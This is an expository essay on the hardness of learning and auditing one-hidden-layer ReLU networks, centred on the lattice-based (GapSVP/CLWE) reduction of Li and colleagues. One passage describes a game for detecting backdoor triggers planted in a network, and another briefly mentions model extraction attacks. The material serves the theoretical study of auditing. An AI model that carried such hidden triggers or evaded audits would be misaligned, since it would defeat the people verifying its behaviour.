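# How hard it is to learn and to audit neural networks with one hidden layer

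## One-hidden-layer networks, and what it means to learn or audit one

A neural network is a function that turns a list of numbers into an output by passing it through many copies of one simple operation, called a unit or neuron. Each unit has adjustable weights, which training sets so that the function fits a body of data. Commercial networks stack their units in many layers, but theorists who want to prove things about networks usually start with a single layer of units between the input and the output. It is called a hidden layer because a user sees only the input and the output.

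Even a network this small raises two practical problems. One is learning it, which means using only its observed behaviour to build a predictor that gives nearly the same outputs. The other is auditing it, which means establishing that it never does some forbidden thing, as someone responsible for its use in a car or a hospital might want to do. Computational complexity theory, the study of how much computing time problems require, addresses whether either problem can be solved efficiently.

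### The network and its folds

Write $x$ for the input, a list of $d$ numbers. The network is

$$f(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{k} a_j\,[\,w_j\cdot x+b_j\,]_+$$

where $[z]_+$ equals $z$ when $z$ is positive and zero otherwise. This operation is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. Each of the $k$ units multiplies the inputs by its own weights $w_j$, adds a bias $b_j$ and applies the ReLU; the network then adds up the results with output weights $a_j$. The number $k$ is the width. Li, Zadik and Zampetakis (2024), in *On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, work with exactly this class and allow any real numbers as weights. The formula has no constant term at the end, but it loses nothing by that, because a unit with zero weights and bias 1 outputs 1 on every input.

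Here is an example with two inputs and three units:

$$f(x_1,x_2)=[x_1]_+ + [x_2]_+ - 2\,[x_1+x_2-1]_+$$

The graph of $f$ is like a sheet of paper lying over the plane. The first unit leaves the sheet flat to the left of the line $x_1=0$ and tilts it upward to the right, which folds it along that line. The second unit folds the sheet along $x_2=0$. The third folds it along $x_1+x_2=1$, bending it downward because the unit's output weight is $-2$. *A simple geometric proof for the benefit of depth in ReLU networks* (2021) describes each unit the same way, as a line with an active side and a side where the unit is zero. Away from the folds, every bracket is either zero or a linear expression, so $f$ is linear there too (in the loose sense that allows a constant).

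| Units switched on | Where | $f$ equals |
|---|---|---|
| none | $x_1\le 0$, $x_2\le 0$ | $0$ |
| first | $x_1>0$, $x_2\le 0$, $x_1+x_2\le 1$ | $x_1$ |
| second | $x_1\le 0$, $x_2>0$, $x_1+x_2\le 1$ | $x_2$ |
| first and second | $x_1>0$, $x_2>0$, $x_1+x_2\le 1$ | $x_1+x_2$ |
| first and third | $x_1>0$, $x_2\le 0$, $x_1+x_2>1$ | $2-x_1-2x_2$ |
| second and third | $x_1\le 0$, $x_2>0$, $x_1+x_2>1$ | $2-2x_1-x_2$ |
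| all three | $x_1>0$, $x_2>0$, $x_1+x_2>1$ | $2-x_1-x_2$ |

The eighth combination, with only the third unit on, never occurs because two numbers that are zero or negative cannot add to more than 1. At the corners of the unit square, the network outputs 0 at (0,0) and (1,1), and 1 at (1,0) and (0,1), so it computes the exclusive-or of two bits, which no single ReLU unit can do.

Three lines can divide a plane into at most seven regions. Pascanu, Montúfar and Bengio (2013), in *On the number of response regions of deep feedforward networks*, show this by adding the lines one at a time. If a new line crosses $m$ old ones at different points, the crossings split it into $m+1$ segments, and each segment cuts one existing region in two. The maximum number of regions therefore goes from 1 to 2, 4 and 7 as the three lines are added. With $d$ inputs, the folds are hyperplanes, which are flat sheets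 of dimension $d-1$, and $k$ units can make at most $\sum_{i=0}^{d}\binom{k}{i}$ regions. For 100 inputs and 200 units, a tiny network by current standards, the maximum is more than $10^{59}$.

What exactly counts as a linear region is less settled than one would expect. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, found six definitions in common use that do not agree. A network from the lecture notes of Bollig (2026), *Verification of Neural Networks*, shows how they come apart:

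$$[x_1-x_2]_+ + [x_2]_+ - [-x_2]_+ = \max(x_1,x_2)$$

The last two units fold the sheet along the same line, $x_2=0$, and their folds cancel, so the function has only two linear pieces. The units have six on-off patterns, of which four cover an area and two occur only on that line. For auditing, the useful regions are usually the cells between the fold lines (four here), because the network follows a single known linear formula on each cell.

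The names for this network are less consistent than the definitions. Li and colleagues count hidden layers, so their network has one and a single neuron has none. Stargalla and colleagues add one to that count and call the network depth two. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, call it a two-layer network, while *On the Number of Linear Regions of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) uses "one-layer" and *Theoretical Exploration of Solutions of Feedforward ReLU Networks* (2022) uses "three-layer". "Three-layer" presumably comes from counting the inputs as a layer, a practice that Bollig also remarks on. It is therefore worth counting the ReLU layers before using a theorem about two-layer networks.

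### Four tasks

In learning from examples, the investigator never sees the weights. What arrives is a stream of pairs, each a random input together with the network's output on it, perhaps with a little noise. Li and colleagues draw the inputs from a standard Gaussian distribution, the bell curve in each coordinate. The learner must return a predictor $h$, and $h$ need not be a network: any function that a computer can evaluate quickly will do. The score is the mean squared error on a fresh random input. A predictor that ignores $x$ can do no better than to output the mean of $f$, which for the exclusive-or network is about 0.40, and its error is then the variance of $f$. Weak learning means beating that constant by a margin that shrinks no faster than some fixed power of $1/d$:

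$$\mathbb{E}\big[(h(x)-f(x))^2\big]\;\le\;\mathrm{Var}(f)-\frac{1}{\mathrm{poly}(d)}$$

This is a very low bar. A proof that no efficient learner clears it would be a strong statement.

Query access lets the learner choose the inputs. Chen, Klivans and Meka (2021), in *Efficiently Learning Any One Hidden Layer ReLU Network From Queries*, set it up so that the learner picks any $x$ and receives $f(x)$, still without seeing the weights. They have in mind model extraction attacks, in which someone reconstructs a model behind a public interface just by sending it inputs. One of their examples shows a limit to this kind of access. Take a single input and three units:

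$$[x-a]_+ + [x-a-\delta]_+ - [2x-2a-\delta]_+$$

This function is zero everywhere except between $a$ and $a+\delta$, where it rises to a small peak. With $a=0.3$ and $\delta=0.001$, an investigator who tries every multiple of 0.01 sees only zeros. Finding the bump takes on the order of $1/\delta$ queries, but anyone who can read the weights can immediately locate the three folds at 0.3, 0.3005 and 0.301.

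Verification takes the network's weights as given. Froese and colleagues describe the problem as deciding whether every input in a set $\mathcal{X}$ yields an output in a set $\mathcal{Y}$. Typically $\mathcal{X}$ is a box or a ball, and linear constraints define $\mathcal{Y}$. For the exclusive-or network, let $\mathcal{X}$ be the unit square and let $\mathcal{Y}$ be all numbers up to 1. Only two of the seven formulas apply inside the square. There, $f$ is $x_1+x_2$ below the diagonal fold, which is at most 1, and $2-x_1-x_2$ above it, which is less than 1, so the property holds. If $\mathcal{X}$ is the whole plane, the property fails, because the input $(2,-1)$ gives 2. A constant unit can subtract any upper limit $c$ from the output, so checking whether the output exceeds $c$ reduces to checking whether the new output exceeds zero. The basic problem is therefore positivity, which is deciding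 whether the network outputs a positive number on some input.

An auditor could go through the regions like this, one at a time, if there were fewer of them. But the large number of regions doesn't prove that auditing is hard, since a better method might not need to visit them all. For example, linear programming, the problem of satisfying a list of linear inequalities, can have solution sets with exponentially many corners, yet *Computational Complexity* (Arora and Barak, 2007) lists it among the problems with fast algorithms.

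Verification can reveal errors that testing misses. Bollig gives a second network with the same shape as the maximum network but untidy weights. It outputs 3.049 on (3, 2), 9.026 on (4, 9) and 92.79 on (4, 93), so it looks like a slightly inaccurate maximum. But it fails when both inputs are negative. All three of its output weights are positive and its final constant is 0.07, so its output never falls below 0.07, whereas the larger of −5 and −5 is −5. To get the certainty that verification offers, someone must first state the property mathematically. Bollig points out that nobody can do this for "the picture shows a dog", though it can be done for "small changes to this picture do not change the label".

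The fourth task is to detect a trigger, a rare input on which someone has made the network behave differently. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) defines this task as a game between an attacker and a defender. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function from some class. The trigger is then drawn at random from the distribution. Next, the attacker picks a second function from the same class, which must differ from the original on the trigger but on no more than a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs overall. The defender receives, with equal probability, either the original function and a fresh random input or the altered function and the trigger, and must tell which pair it has.

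Like a verifier, this defender has the complete description of the function. But the defender has to judge one given input, without a specification of the correct output. Learning differs from both tasks. A predictor with a tiny mean squared error can miss a narrow bump entirely, so learning a function well is not enough to audit it for rare behaviour.

### What a worst-case audit has to do

A worst-case audit is an efficient procedure that answers correctly for every network in a class, including networks that an adversary wrote by hand to defeat it. The property being audited may also concern every possible input. A tool that is correct on all networks produced by ordinary training but wrong on a few contrived weight settings may be useful, but it is not a worst-case audit. Chen and colleagues make the same distinction for learning. Earlier experimental attacks dealt with trained networks,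 while they study arbitrary weights, where near-duplicate units can almost cancel and leave a bump.

An "efficient" method runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps stays below some fixed power of $n$, the length of the problem's description. For an audit, that description is the list of weights written out in digits. When $n$ is 1,000, a method that takes $n^3$ steps needs a billion steps, while one that takes $2^n$ needs about $10^{301}$.

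NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose yes-answers have short proofs that a computer can check in polynomial time. Arora and Barak compare it to a crossword, which is much harder to solve than to check once someone else has filled it in. Their first formal example is the independent set problem: does a given graph contain at least $k$ points with no edge between any two of them? A list of such points is the proof. Positivity has the same form. Whoever claims that a network outputs a positive number somewhere can exhibit the input, and anyone can then evaluate the network on it. (If such an input exists at all, one with reasonably few digits exists, because linear inequalities carve out each region.)

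The reverse question is whether the output stays at or below zero on all inputs. A single input with a positive output refutes this claim, but there is no obvious short proof that it is true. Problems whose no-answers have short, checkable proofs form the class coNP, which includes the question of whether a network is safe on every input. *NP versus Co-NP*, a set of lecture slides by Lapinskas, illustrates this with logical formulas. A satisfying assignment shows that a formula is satisfiable, but nothing so brief seems to show that one is unsatisfiable. The two versions of the question are equally hard to solve, since flipping the answer of an algorithm for one gives an algorithm for the other.

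A reduction from problem B to problem C is a fast translation of each instance of B into an instance of C with the same answer. For example, swapping the edges and non-edges of a graph turns the search for $k$ points with no edges among them into a search for $k$ points with all possible edges among them. A fast algorithm for C then gives a fast algorithm for B, so C is at least as hard as B. To show that auditing is hard, one therefore translates a known hard problem into an audit, not the other way around. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it. Nobody has proved that NP-hard problems lack fast algorithms, but a fast algorithm for any one of them would give fast algorithms for every problem in NP, and most researchers believe that P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time, is smaller than NP.

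### Hard somewhere, or hard at random

NP-hardness is a claim about the worst case. If P and NP differ, no fast algorithm is right on all instances of an NP-hard problem, but the hard instances could be common or rare. *Algorithmic Applications of Hypergraph and Partition Containers* (2022) gives the example of deciding whether a graph has a path that visits every point exactly once. This problem is NP-complete (NP-hard and itself in NP), yet one method solves it on random graphs in linear expected time.

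Cryptography needs more than this because its security depends on problems that are hard on average, as *Hardness Amplification of Optimization Problems* (2019) explains. A cipher is worthless if only a few of its keys resist attack. Cryptographers therefore assume that no efficient algorithm can solve instances drawn at random from a distribution that anyone can sample. Nobody knows how to derive such an assumption from P ≠ NP. Lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, offer a partial substitute. *A Tutorial Introduction to Lattice-based Cryptography and Homomorphic Encryption* (2022) credits Ajtai with the first result of this kind, in 1996. He showed that an algorithm that solved random instances of his problem would also solve the hardest instances of a lattice problem. Li and colleagues build on a later result, which reduces the worst-case lattice problem GapSVP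 to the random problem CLWE.

If P and NP differ, NP-hardness rules out an efficient worst-case audit, because a single family of bad networks is enough to defeat one. It doesn't show whether training ever produces a member of that family. Average-case hardness is a stronger result, since the hard instances are typical of the random procedure that generates them. But that procedure is constructed for the proof and may look nothing like ordinary training. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) cautions that, for learning, such a lower bound is only as strong as the assumption behind it and the distribution that the cryptographic scheme generates.

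Hardness for one-hidden-layer networks matters because it carries over to larger networks. A deeper network can compute any one-hidden-layer function in its first layer and pass the result through the remaining layers unchanged, using the identity $z=[z]_+-[-z]_+$. A worst-case audit for deeper networks would therefore also work for one-hidden-layer networks, so if these have no such audit, neither does any class that can represent them. This seems to include nearly every architecture in use, but it may not include every useful class, because restricting the weights, the width, or how the network was produced might exclude the hard cases. This leaves the question of whether any useful class of networks is auditable if even one-hidden-layer networks are hard.

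## Why learning from random examples is as hard as a lattice problem

The evidence that learning is hard concerns the average case. Li and colleagues proved that an efficient learner for one-hidden-layer networks would give an efficient algorithm for GapSVP, a lattice problem whose difficulty cryptographers rely on.

The theorem assumes standard Gaussian inputs in $d$ dimensions. Each label is the network's output plus independent Gaussian noise, whose variance $\sigma^2$ can be any inverse polynomial in $d$, such as $1/d^{100}$. The width $k$ can be any polynomially bounded function of $d$ that grows faster than $\sqrt{d\log d}$. If a polynomial-time algorithm weakly learns every network of this width with probability at least 2/3, then a quantum computer can solve GapSVP to within a polynomial factor in polynomial time.

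These conditions favor the learner. It knows the distribution of the inputs, and the noise can be tiny. The networks can also be small, since a width of $\sqrt d\,\log d$ is enough for the hardness result. For large $d$, that is far fewer hidden units than input coordinates. So strange data or heavy noise can't explain a failure to learn here.

The proof uses CLWE, the problem of detecting a hidden direction in random data. *Continuous LWE* (Bruna, Regev and colleagues, 2020) had already reduced the lattice problem GapSVP to CLWE, so the proof only had to show how to build a CLWE solver from a network learner.

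### Short vectors in lattices

Take $d$ linearly independent vectors $b_1,\dots,b_d$ and form all their combinations with whole-number coefficients:

$$\Lambda=\{\lambda_1b_1+\dots+\lambda_db_d \;:\; \lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_d \text{ whole numbers}\}$$

The resulting set of points is a lattice, and the vectors $b_i$ are a basis for it. A lattice has many bases, and some of them make its structure hard to see. For example, the vectors $(5,8)$ and $(8,13)$ have lengths of about 9.4 and 15.3. But 13 times the first minus 8 times the second is $(1,0)$, and a similar combination gives $(0,1)$. The lattice is therefore the set of all points with whole-number coordinates, and its shortest nonzero vectors have length 1. Such combinations are easy to find by hand in two dimensions, but nobody knows how to find them efficiently in hundreds of dimensions.

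GapSVP, the gap version of the shortest vector problem, turns this into a yes-or-no question. The input is a lattice $\Lambda$, described by a basis, and a length $t$. The solver must decide whether the length $\lambda_1(\Lambda)$ of the shortest nonzero vector is less than $t$ or at least $\alpha t$, where the factor $\alpha\geq 1$ can depend on $d$. Either answer is accepted for lattices between the two cases, so a larger $\alpha$ makes the problem easier. With $d=400$, $t=1$ and $\alpha=d^2$, the solver has to decide whether some nonzero vector is shorter than 1 or all of them have length at least 160,000.

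The problem seems to be hard even with a gap this wide. Li and colleagues adopt the standard conjecture that no polynomial-time algorithm, even on a quantum computer, solves GapSVP to within any polynomial factor. The conjecture applies only to the worst case.

### A hidden direction, seen modulo 1

CLWE stands for continuous learning with errors. It is a continuous relative of LWE, a problem about noisy linear equations modulo a whole number that underlies many lattice-based ciphers. To generate CLWE data, pick a unit vector $w$ in $d$ dimensions uniformly at random and keep it secret. Then draw standard Gaussian inputs $x$ and publish each one with the label

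$$z=\gamma\, w\cdot x+\xi_0 \pmod 1$$

Here $\gamma$ is a fixed frequency, and $\xi_0$ is Gaussian noise with a small variance $\beta$. Reducing modulo 1 means adding or subtracting whole numbers until the result lies between $-1/2$ and $1/2$. For example, with $w=(0.6,0.8)$, $\gamma=3$ and noise of 0.01 on each label, the input $(0.5,-0.2)$ has $w\cdot x=0.14$, so its label is $0.42+0.01=0.43$. The input $(2,-0.8)$, which points the same way but is four times as long, gives $1.68+0.01=1.69$, so its label is $1.69-2=-0.31$.

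The solver receives a batch of pairs $(x,z)$ and must decide whether they all come from this process with the same $w$, or whether every $z$ is uniformly random and independent of its $x$. It succeeds if its probability of reporting that there is a hidden direction differs between the two cases by at least an inverse polynomial in $d$. It doesn't have to find $w$, or even be right most of the time.

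Bruna and colleagues proved that if $\gamma\ge 2\sqrt d$ and the noise is at least an inverse polynomial, an efficient CLWE solver gives an efficient quantum algorithm for GapSVP with a polynomial factor $\alpha$. Their Gaussian inputs have variance $1/2\pi$ in each coordinate. For inputs of variance 1, their condition on $\gamma$ becomes about $\gamma\ge 0.8\sqrt d$, so the $2\sqrt d$ that Li and colleagues use more than satisfies it. The noise is essential, because without it a known lattice algorithm finds $w$ in polynomial time.

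Every lattice $L$ has a dual lattice, which consists of the vectors whose inner product with each vector of $L$ is a whole number. Suppose we are given only the sum $u+v$ of an unknown point $u$ of the dual lattice and a small unknown offset $v$, and we want to find $v$. We can draw a random vector $y$ from $L$ and compute $y\cdot(u+v)$, which equals $y\cdot v$ modulo 1 because $y\cdot u$ is a whole number. So without knowing $v$, we can produce as many values of $y\cdot v$ modulo 1 as we have vectors $y$. Up to scaling, each $y$ and its value form a CLWE example whose secret direction is the direction of $v$. CLWE inputs vary continuously, so the reduction adds a little Gaussian noise to the lattice vectors $y$, which makes the labels noisy too.

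A CLWE solver outputs only yes or no, but that is enough to locate the offset $v$. If we subtract a guess from $u+v$ and generate examples from the result, how often the solver reports a hidden direction depends on how far the guess is from $v$. Bruna and colleagues therefore change the guess in random steps, using the solver to reject steps that lead away from $v$, until the guess is close enough.

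The quantum part of the argument comes from Regev's earlier proof for LWE. Given a method for finding offsets, a quantum computer can draw new random vectors from $L$ that are shorter than the ones it started with. If the old vectors have typical width $r$, the new ones have width about $r\sqrt d/\gamma$, so the condition $\gamma\ge 2\sqrt d$ ensures that every round at least halves the width. The procedure starts with very long lattice vectors, which are easy to draw, and repeats the round until the vectors are short enough to settle GapSVP. Gupte, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan (2022), in *Continuous LWE is as Hard as LWE*, later gave a reduction directly from LWE, so the hardness of CLWE also follows from the hardness of that more familiar problem.

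CLWE is hard for a typical $w$, not only for specially chosen ones. Bruna and colleagues show this by applying one random rotation to all the inputs. The rotated inputs are still standard Gaussian and their labels are still valid, but the secret direction is now uniformly random. An algorithm that works for random directions therefore works for every direction.

### From CLWE labels to noisy outputs

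A network learner expects real-valued outputs with Gaussian noise, and CLWE labels are noisy numbers that wrap around at the ends of an interval. To convert one into the other, choose a function $\phi$ that is 1-periodic, so that adding a whole number to its argument changes nothing, and 1-Lipschitz, so that its output never changes by more than its input does. Its values should also stay between $-1$ and 1. Song, Zadik and Bruna (2021), in *On the Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Single Periodic Neurons*, had the idea of applying such a function to the CLWE label:

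$$\phi(z)=\phi(\gamma\,w\cdot x+\xi_0)=\phi(\gamma\,w\cdot x)+\xi'$$

The first equality holds because reduction modulo 1 subtracts a whole number, which does not change the value of $\phi$. In the second, $\xi'$ is the remaining error, and the Lipschitz property gives $|\xi'|\le|\xi_0|$. The result no longer contains the modulo operation and is an ordinary regression example for the function $\phi(\gamma\,w\cdot x)$.

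But $\xi'$ is added inside $\phi$, so the error it causes in the output depends on the input. $\phi$ will eventually be a triangle wave that rises with slope 1 from $-1/4$ to $1/4$, falls with slope $-1$, and so on. In the toy case, the argument 0.42 lies on a falling stretch, where the exact output is 0.08 and the noisy argument 0.43 gives 0.07. Noise of $+0.01$ has become an error of $-0.01$. On a rising stretch it would have kept its sign, and close to a peak it can vanish, because 0.245 and 0.255 both give 0.245. A learner whose guarantee covers only independent Gaussian noise might fail on such data. Song and colleagues avoided this problem by assuming a learner that tolerates any small error, even one that an adversary picks. This left open whether the hardness came from the networks or from the adversary.

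Li and colleagues closed that gap by adding more noise. To each $\phi(z)$ they add fresh Gaussian noise $\xi$ of variance $\sigma^2$, with $\sigma$ much larger than the CLWE noise, so that it drowns out the distorted error. The relevant measure is the total variation distance between two distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any event. Fix $x$ and $\xi_0$. The label $\phi(\gamma\,w\cdot x+\xi_0)+\xi$ and the ideal label $\phi(\gamma\,w\cdot x)+\xi$ are then two bell curves of the same width $\sigma$, whose centres are at most $|\xi_0|$ apart. By a standard inequality (Pinsker's), their distance is at most $|\xi_0|/2\sigma$. Averaging over $\xi_0$ gives

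$$\mathrm{TV}\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{|\xi_0|}{2\sigma}\right]=\frac{\sqrt\beta}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,\sigma}$$

The distance for a batch of $m_1$ examples is at most $m_1$ times the distance for one example, and switching between the two kinds of batch changes the probability of any outcome of an algorithm by at most the batch distance. For example, if a learner uses 1,000 examples with $\sigma=0.1$ and the CLWE noise has standard deviation $\sqrt\beta=10^{-6}$, the bound is about $4\times10^{-6}$ per example and 0.004 for the whole batch. The learner's chance of success on the converted data is then within 0.004 of its chance on data with true Gaussian noise.

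This works because the reduction chooses $\beta$ after the learner's $\sigma$ and polynomial number of examples are fixed. It takes $\sqrt\beta$ to be at most $\sigma/(100\,m_1)$, which is still an inverse polynomial. CLWE is hard at every inverse-polynomial noise level, so the reduction can always choose such a $\beta$.

### A triangle wave made of ReLUs

So far the target function $\phi(\gamma\,w\cdot x)$ is a periodic wave, and no finite ReLU network is periodic on the whole line. Song and colleagues had pointed out that a network can approximate such a wave, but an approximation error could be too large for the masking argument. Li and colleagues instead chose a wave that a network can reproduce exactly on a long interval. For every whole number $k$,

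$$\phi(t)=\begin{cases} t-k, & k-\tfrac14\le t\le k+\tfrac14\\[2pt] \tfrac12-(t-k), & k+\tfrac14\le t\le k+\tfrac34\end{cases}$$

This is the triangle wave from the toy case. For a whole number $R$, the following sum of $4R+2$ ReLUs equals $\phi(t)$ for all $t$ between $-R$ and $R$, and equals zero outside:

$$\mathrm{nn}(t)=[t+R]_+-[t-R]_++2\sum_{k=1}^{2R}\Big(\big[t+R+\tfrac14-k\big]_+-\big[t+R+\tfrac34-k\big]_+\Big)$$

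For $R=1$ there are six units. Sorted by the position of their folds, they are

$$\mathrm{nn}(t)=[t+1]_+-2[t+\tfrac34]_++2[t+\tfrac14]_+-2[t-\tfrac14]_++2[t-\tfrac34]_+-[t-1]_+$$

The function is flat until $t=-1$, where the first unit switches on and gives it slope 1. At $-3/4$ the next unit subtracts 2 from the slope, which makes it $-1$. At $-1/4$ another unit adds 2, which brings the slope back to 1. The slope keeps alternating between $-1$ and 1 until the last unit, at $t=1$, returns it to zero. The table shows what each unit contributes at several points.

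| $t$ | $[t+1]_+$ | $-2[t+\frac34]_+$ | $2[t+\frac14]_+$ | $-2[t-\frac14]_+$ | $2[t-\frac34]_+$ | $-[t-1]_+$ | Sum | $\phi(t)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 1 | −1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 1.25 | −2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.3 | 1.3 | −2.1 | 1.1 | −0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.75 | 1.75 | −3 | 2 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
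| 1 | 2 | −3.5 | 2.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.25 | 2.25 | −4 | 3 | −2 | 1 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

The last row lies outside the range, and there the network and the wave disagree.

Substituting $t=\gamma\,w\cdot x$ gives a network with $d$ inputs. Its units all have the weight vector $\gamma w$ and differ only in bias and output weight, so the network still has a single hidden layer. The network agrees with the periodic wave whenever $|w\cdot x|\le R/\gamma$. Since $w$ is a unit vector, $w\cdot x$ is a standard Gaussian, and large values are extremely rare.

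With $d=400$ inputs, the condition $\gamma\ge2\sqrt d$ allows $\gamma=40$. Choosing $R=200$ gives a network of $4\times200+2=802$ units that follows the wave exactly as long as $w\cdot x$ stays within 5 standard deviations of zero. A Gaussian number falls outside that range with probability of about 6 in 10 million. Even then the outputs differ by at most 1/4, and the label noise partly covers the difference. Li and colleagues bound the total variation distance per example by

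$$\frac{1}{8\sigma}\,\Pr\big[\,|w\cdot x|\ge R/\gamma\,\big]$$

With $\sigma=0.1$, this is about $7\times10^{-7}$ per example, or 0.0007 for a batch of 1,000 examples. The learner could hardly tell that the data come from an endless wave rather than a network with 802 units.

The width in the theorem comes from the Gaussian tail beyond $R/\gamma$, which shrinks roughly like $\exp(-R^2/2\gamma^2)$. If $R/\gamma$ were a constant multiple of $\sqrt{\log d}$, the tail would be an inverse polynomial, and a learner with a large enough polynomial number of examples could draw one from it. For the tail to stay below every inverse polynomial, $R/\gamma$ has to grow faster than $\sqrt{\log d}$. With $\gamma=2\sqrt d$, this means that $R$, and with it the number of units, has to grow faster than $\sqrt{d\log d}$.

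This network's 802 folds are parallel hyperplanes perpendicular to $w$, so they cut the input space into only 803 slabs. The network therefore isn't hard to learn because of a large number of regions.

### Turning the learner into a detector

Suppose we have an efficient weak learner for one-hidden-layer networks that beats the best constant predictor by $\varepsilon$. To solve CLWE with it, we take a batch of pairs $(x,z)$ of unknown origin and replace each label $z$ by $\phi(z)+\xi$, with fresh noise $\xi$ each time. We run the learner on the first $m_1$ pairs to get a predictor $h$, and clip its predictions to $[-1,1]$, which can only reduce the error because $\phi$ stays in that interval. The remaining $m_2$ pairs serve as a test set. We then generate a second test set of the same size in which the $z$ values are uniform noise, and convert its labels in the same way. If the average squared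 error of $h$ is lower on the first test set than on the second by at least $\varepsilon/5$, we report a hidden direction. Otherwise we report noise.

If the original labels were noise, both test sets come from the same distribution. The learner has no guarantee on such data and may return a useless $h$, but the average errors of $h$ on the two sets still estimate the same number. For a large enough polynomial $m_2$, these averages differ by at most $\varepsilon/10$ except with tiny probability, so the detector reports noise.

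If there was a hidden direction, the converted data are almost the same as examples from a network with Gaussian noise. The learner therefore succeeds with probability at least about 0.65, slightly less than the 2/3 in its guarantee. When it succeeds, $h$ beats the best constant by $\varepsilon$ on ideal data. Li and colleagues then bound how much of this advantage is lost. The distorted CLWE noise reduces it by up to $\varepsilon/5$. It can shrink by another $\varepsilon/5$ because $\gamma\,w\cdot x$ modulo 1 isn't perfectly uniform, so the constant that is best for pure noise may have a slightly higher error on real data. No predictor can beat the best constant on pure noise, so the true error of $h$ is lower on the original data than on the generated data by at least $3\varepsilon/5$. Each of the two errors is estimated from a finite test set and can be off by up to $\varepsilon/5$, which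 leaves a measured gap of at least $\varepsilon/5$, the threshold of the test.

So the detector reports a hidden direction about 65% of the time when there is one, and almost never when there isn't. The difference between these rates is far larger than the inverse-polynomial advantage that a CLWE solver needs. The detector runs in polynomial time on a classical computer. An efficient learner would therefore solve CLWE and, through the quantum reduction from GapSVP to CLWE, GapSVP as well.

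The argument applies whether the learner uses gradient descent, algebra or a method not yet invented, and the learner's predictor need not resemble a network. But the theorem is asymptotic, so it rules out methods whose running time stays polynomial as $d$ grows without giving a running time for $d=400$.

### What the examples look like without the direction

This function is hard to learn even though it is so regular. In the example with 400 inputs, the triangle wave, the frequency 40, all 802 biases and all the output weights could be public, leaving only the direction $w$ unknown. Anyone who could read the weights could find $w$ immediately, because every unit's weight vector is a multiple of it. Plotting the labels against $w\cdot x$ would then show a clean zigzag.

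The wave's high frequency hides the pattern from a learner who does not know $w$. One period is $1/40=0.025$ wide along $w$, whereas a typical input has length 20, so a random input lands at an essentially random point within a period. For the endless wave, the distribution of this point differs from uniform by order $\exp(-2\pi^2\gamma^2)$, which is about $10^{-13716}$ for $\gamma=40$. The labels alone therefore contain almost no information about $w$.

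Looking along a direction that is nearly right does not help either. Suppose an investigator guesses a unit vector $v$ at an angle of only 8 degrees to $w$ and plots the labels against $v\cdot x$. Once $v\cdot x$ is known, $w\cdot x$ is still uncertain by about 0.14, or between five and six full periods at this frequency. The labels at any given value of $v\cdot x$ are therefore spread over the whole cycle, and their distribution differs from that of pure noise by less than one part in $10^{260}$. The investigator cannot tell from the plot that the guess was close or which way to move it.

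Fitting a straight line to the data fails for the same reason. Every upward stretch of the wave has a downward stretch next to it, and the two cancel almost perfectly in the average. For the endless wave, the best linear fit has a slope below $10^{-13000}$. The actual network stops at $R=200$, and this cut-off produces a larger slope of about $10^{-8}$ along $w$. Detecting that slope amid the variation in the labels would take more than 100 trillion examples. In the theorem, $R/\gamma$ increases with $d$, so this slope also shrinks faster than any inverse polynomial in $d$.

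The inputs of CLWE examples whose label $z$ is close to zero lie in thin parallel layers, which Bruna and colleagues compare to pancakes. The layers are perpendicular to $w$ and about $1/\gamma$ apart. They are obvious when the inputs are projected onto $w$, but in most other directions the inputs look like an ordinary Gaussian. The layers also slightly change the spread of the inputs along $w$, but this change is exponentially small in $\gamma^2$, so measuring it takes a number of examples exponential in $\gamma^2$. At $\gamma=2\sqrt d$, this method takes exponential time in $d$. When $\gamma$ grows as a fixed power of $d$ smaller than $\sqrt d$, it takes less than exponential time, which is why the hardness proof can't go much below frequencies of order $\sqrt d$.

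These failed attempts don't prove that every method fails; the theorem relies on the lattice assumption for that. But they do show that the data give little sign that a guess is close until it is almost exactly right. Song and colleagues showed that, with a cosine wave in place of the triangle wave, a guess within $1/(4\pi\gamma)$ of $w$ is good enough for weak learning. With $\gamma=40$, that distance is about 0.002. A random direction in 400 dimensions comes that close with probability below $10^{-1000}$.

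The examples do contain enough information to find $w$, up to its sign, when the noise is below a small constant. Song and colleagues gave an algorithm that does this for the cosine wave. It lays a fine net of candidate directions over the sphere, counts how many examples are consistent with each candidate, and returns the one with the highest count. For a fixed noise level, the number of examples it needs grows only roughly as $d\log\gamma$. With $d=400$, $\gamma=40$ and noise of about 0.0001, their formula gives roughly 230,000 examples to find $w$ approximately, which would be easy to collect. But the algorithm has to score every direction in the net, and there are more than $10^{1500}$ of them.

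## Other hardness results for learning, and how far their assumptions can be trusted

Li and colleagues' hardness proof covers networks with one hidden layer, Gaussian inputs, mild noise and all efficient algorithms. No earlier proof met all four conditions. The earlier proofs are still worth knowing because some don't assume that lattice problems are hard, and several cover networks whose labels contain no noise.

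### Inputs that come from a cipher

*Cryptographic Hardness for Learning Intersections of Halfspaces* (Klivans and Sherstov, 2009) does not assume Gaussian inputs. A halfspace test outputs 1 if the input lies on a given side of a hyperplane and −1 otherwise. An intersection of $k$ halfspaces accepts the inputs that pass all $k$ tests $g_1,\dots,g_k$. As *From Approximation to Emergence* explains, one more threshold unit can check this, because the sum $g_1+\dots+g_k-k+1$ equals 1 if every test succeeds and is at most −1 if any test fails. An intersection of halfspaces is therefore a network with one hidden layer of threshold units.

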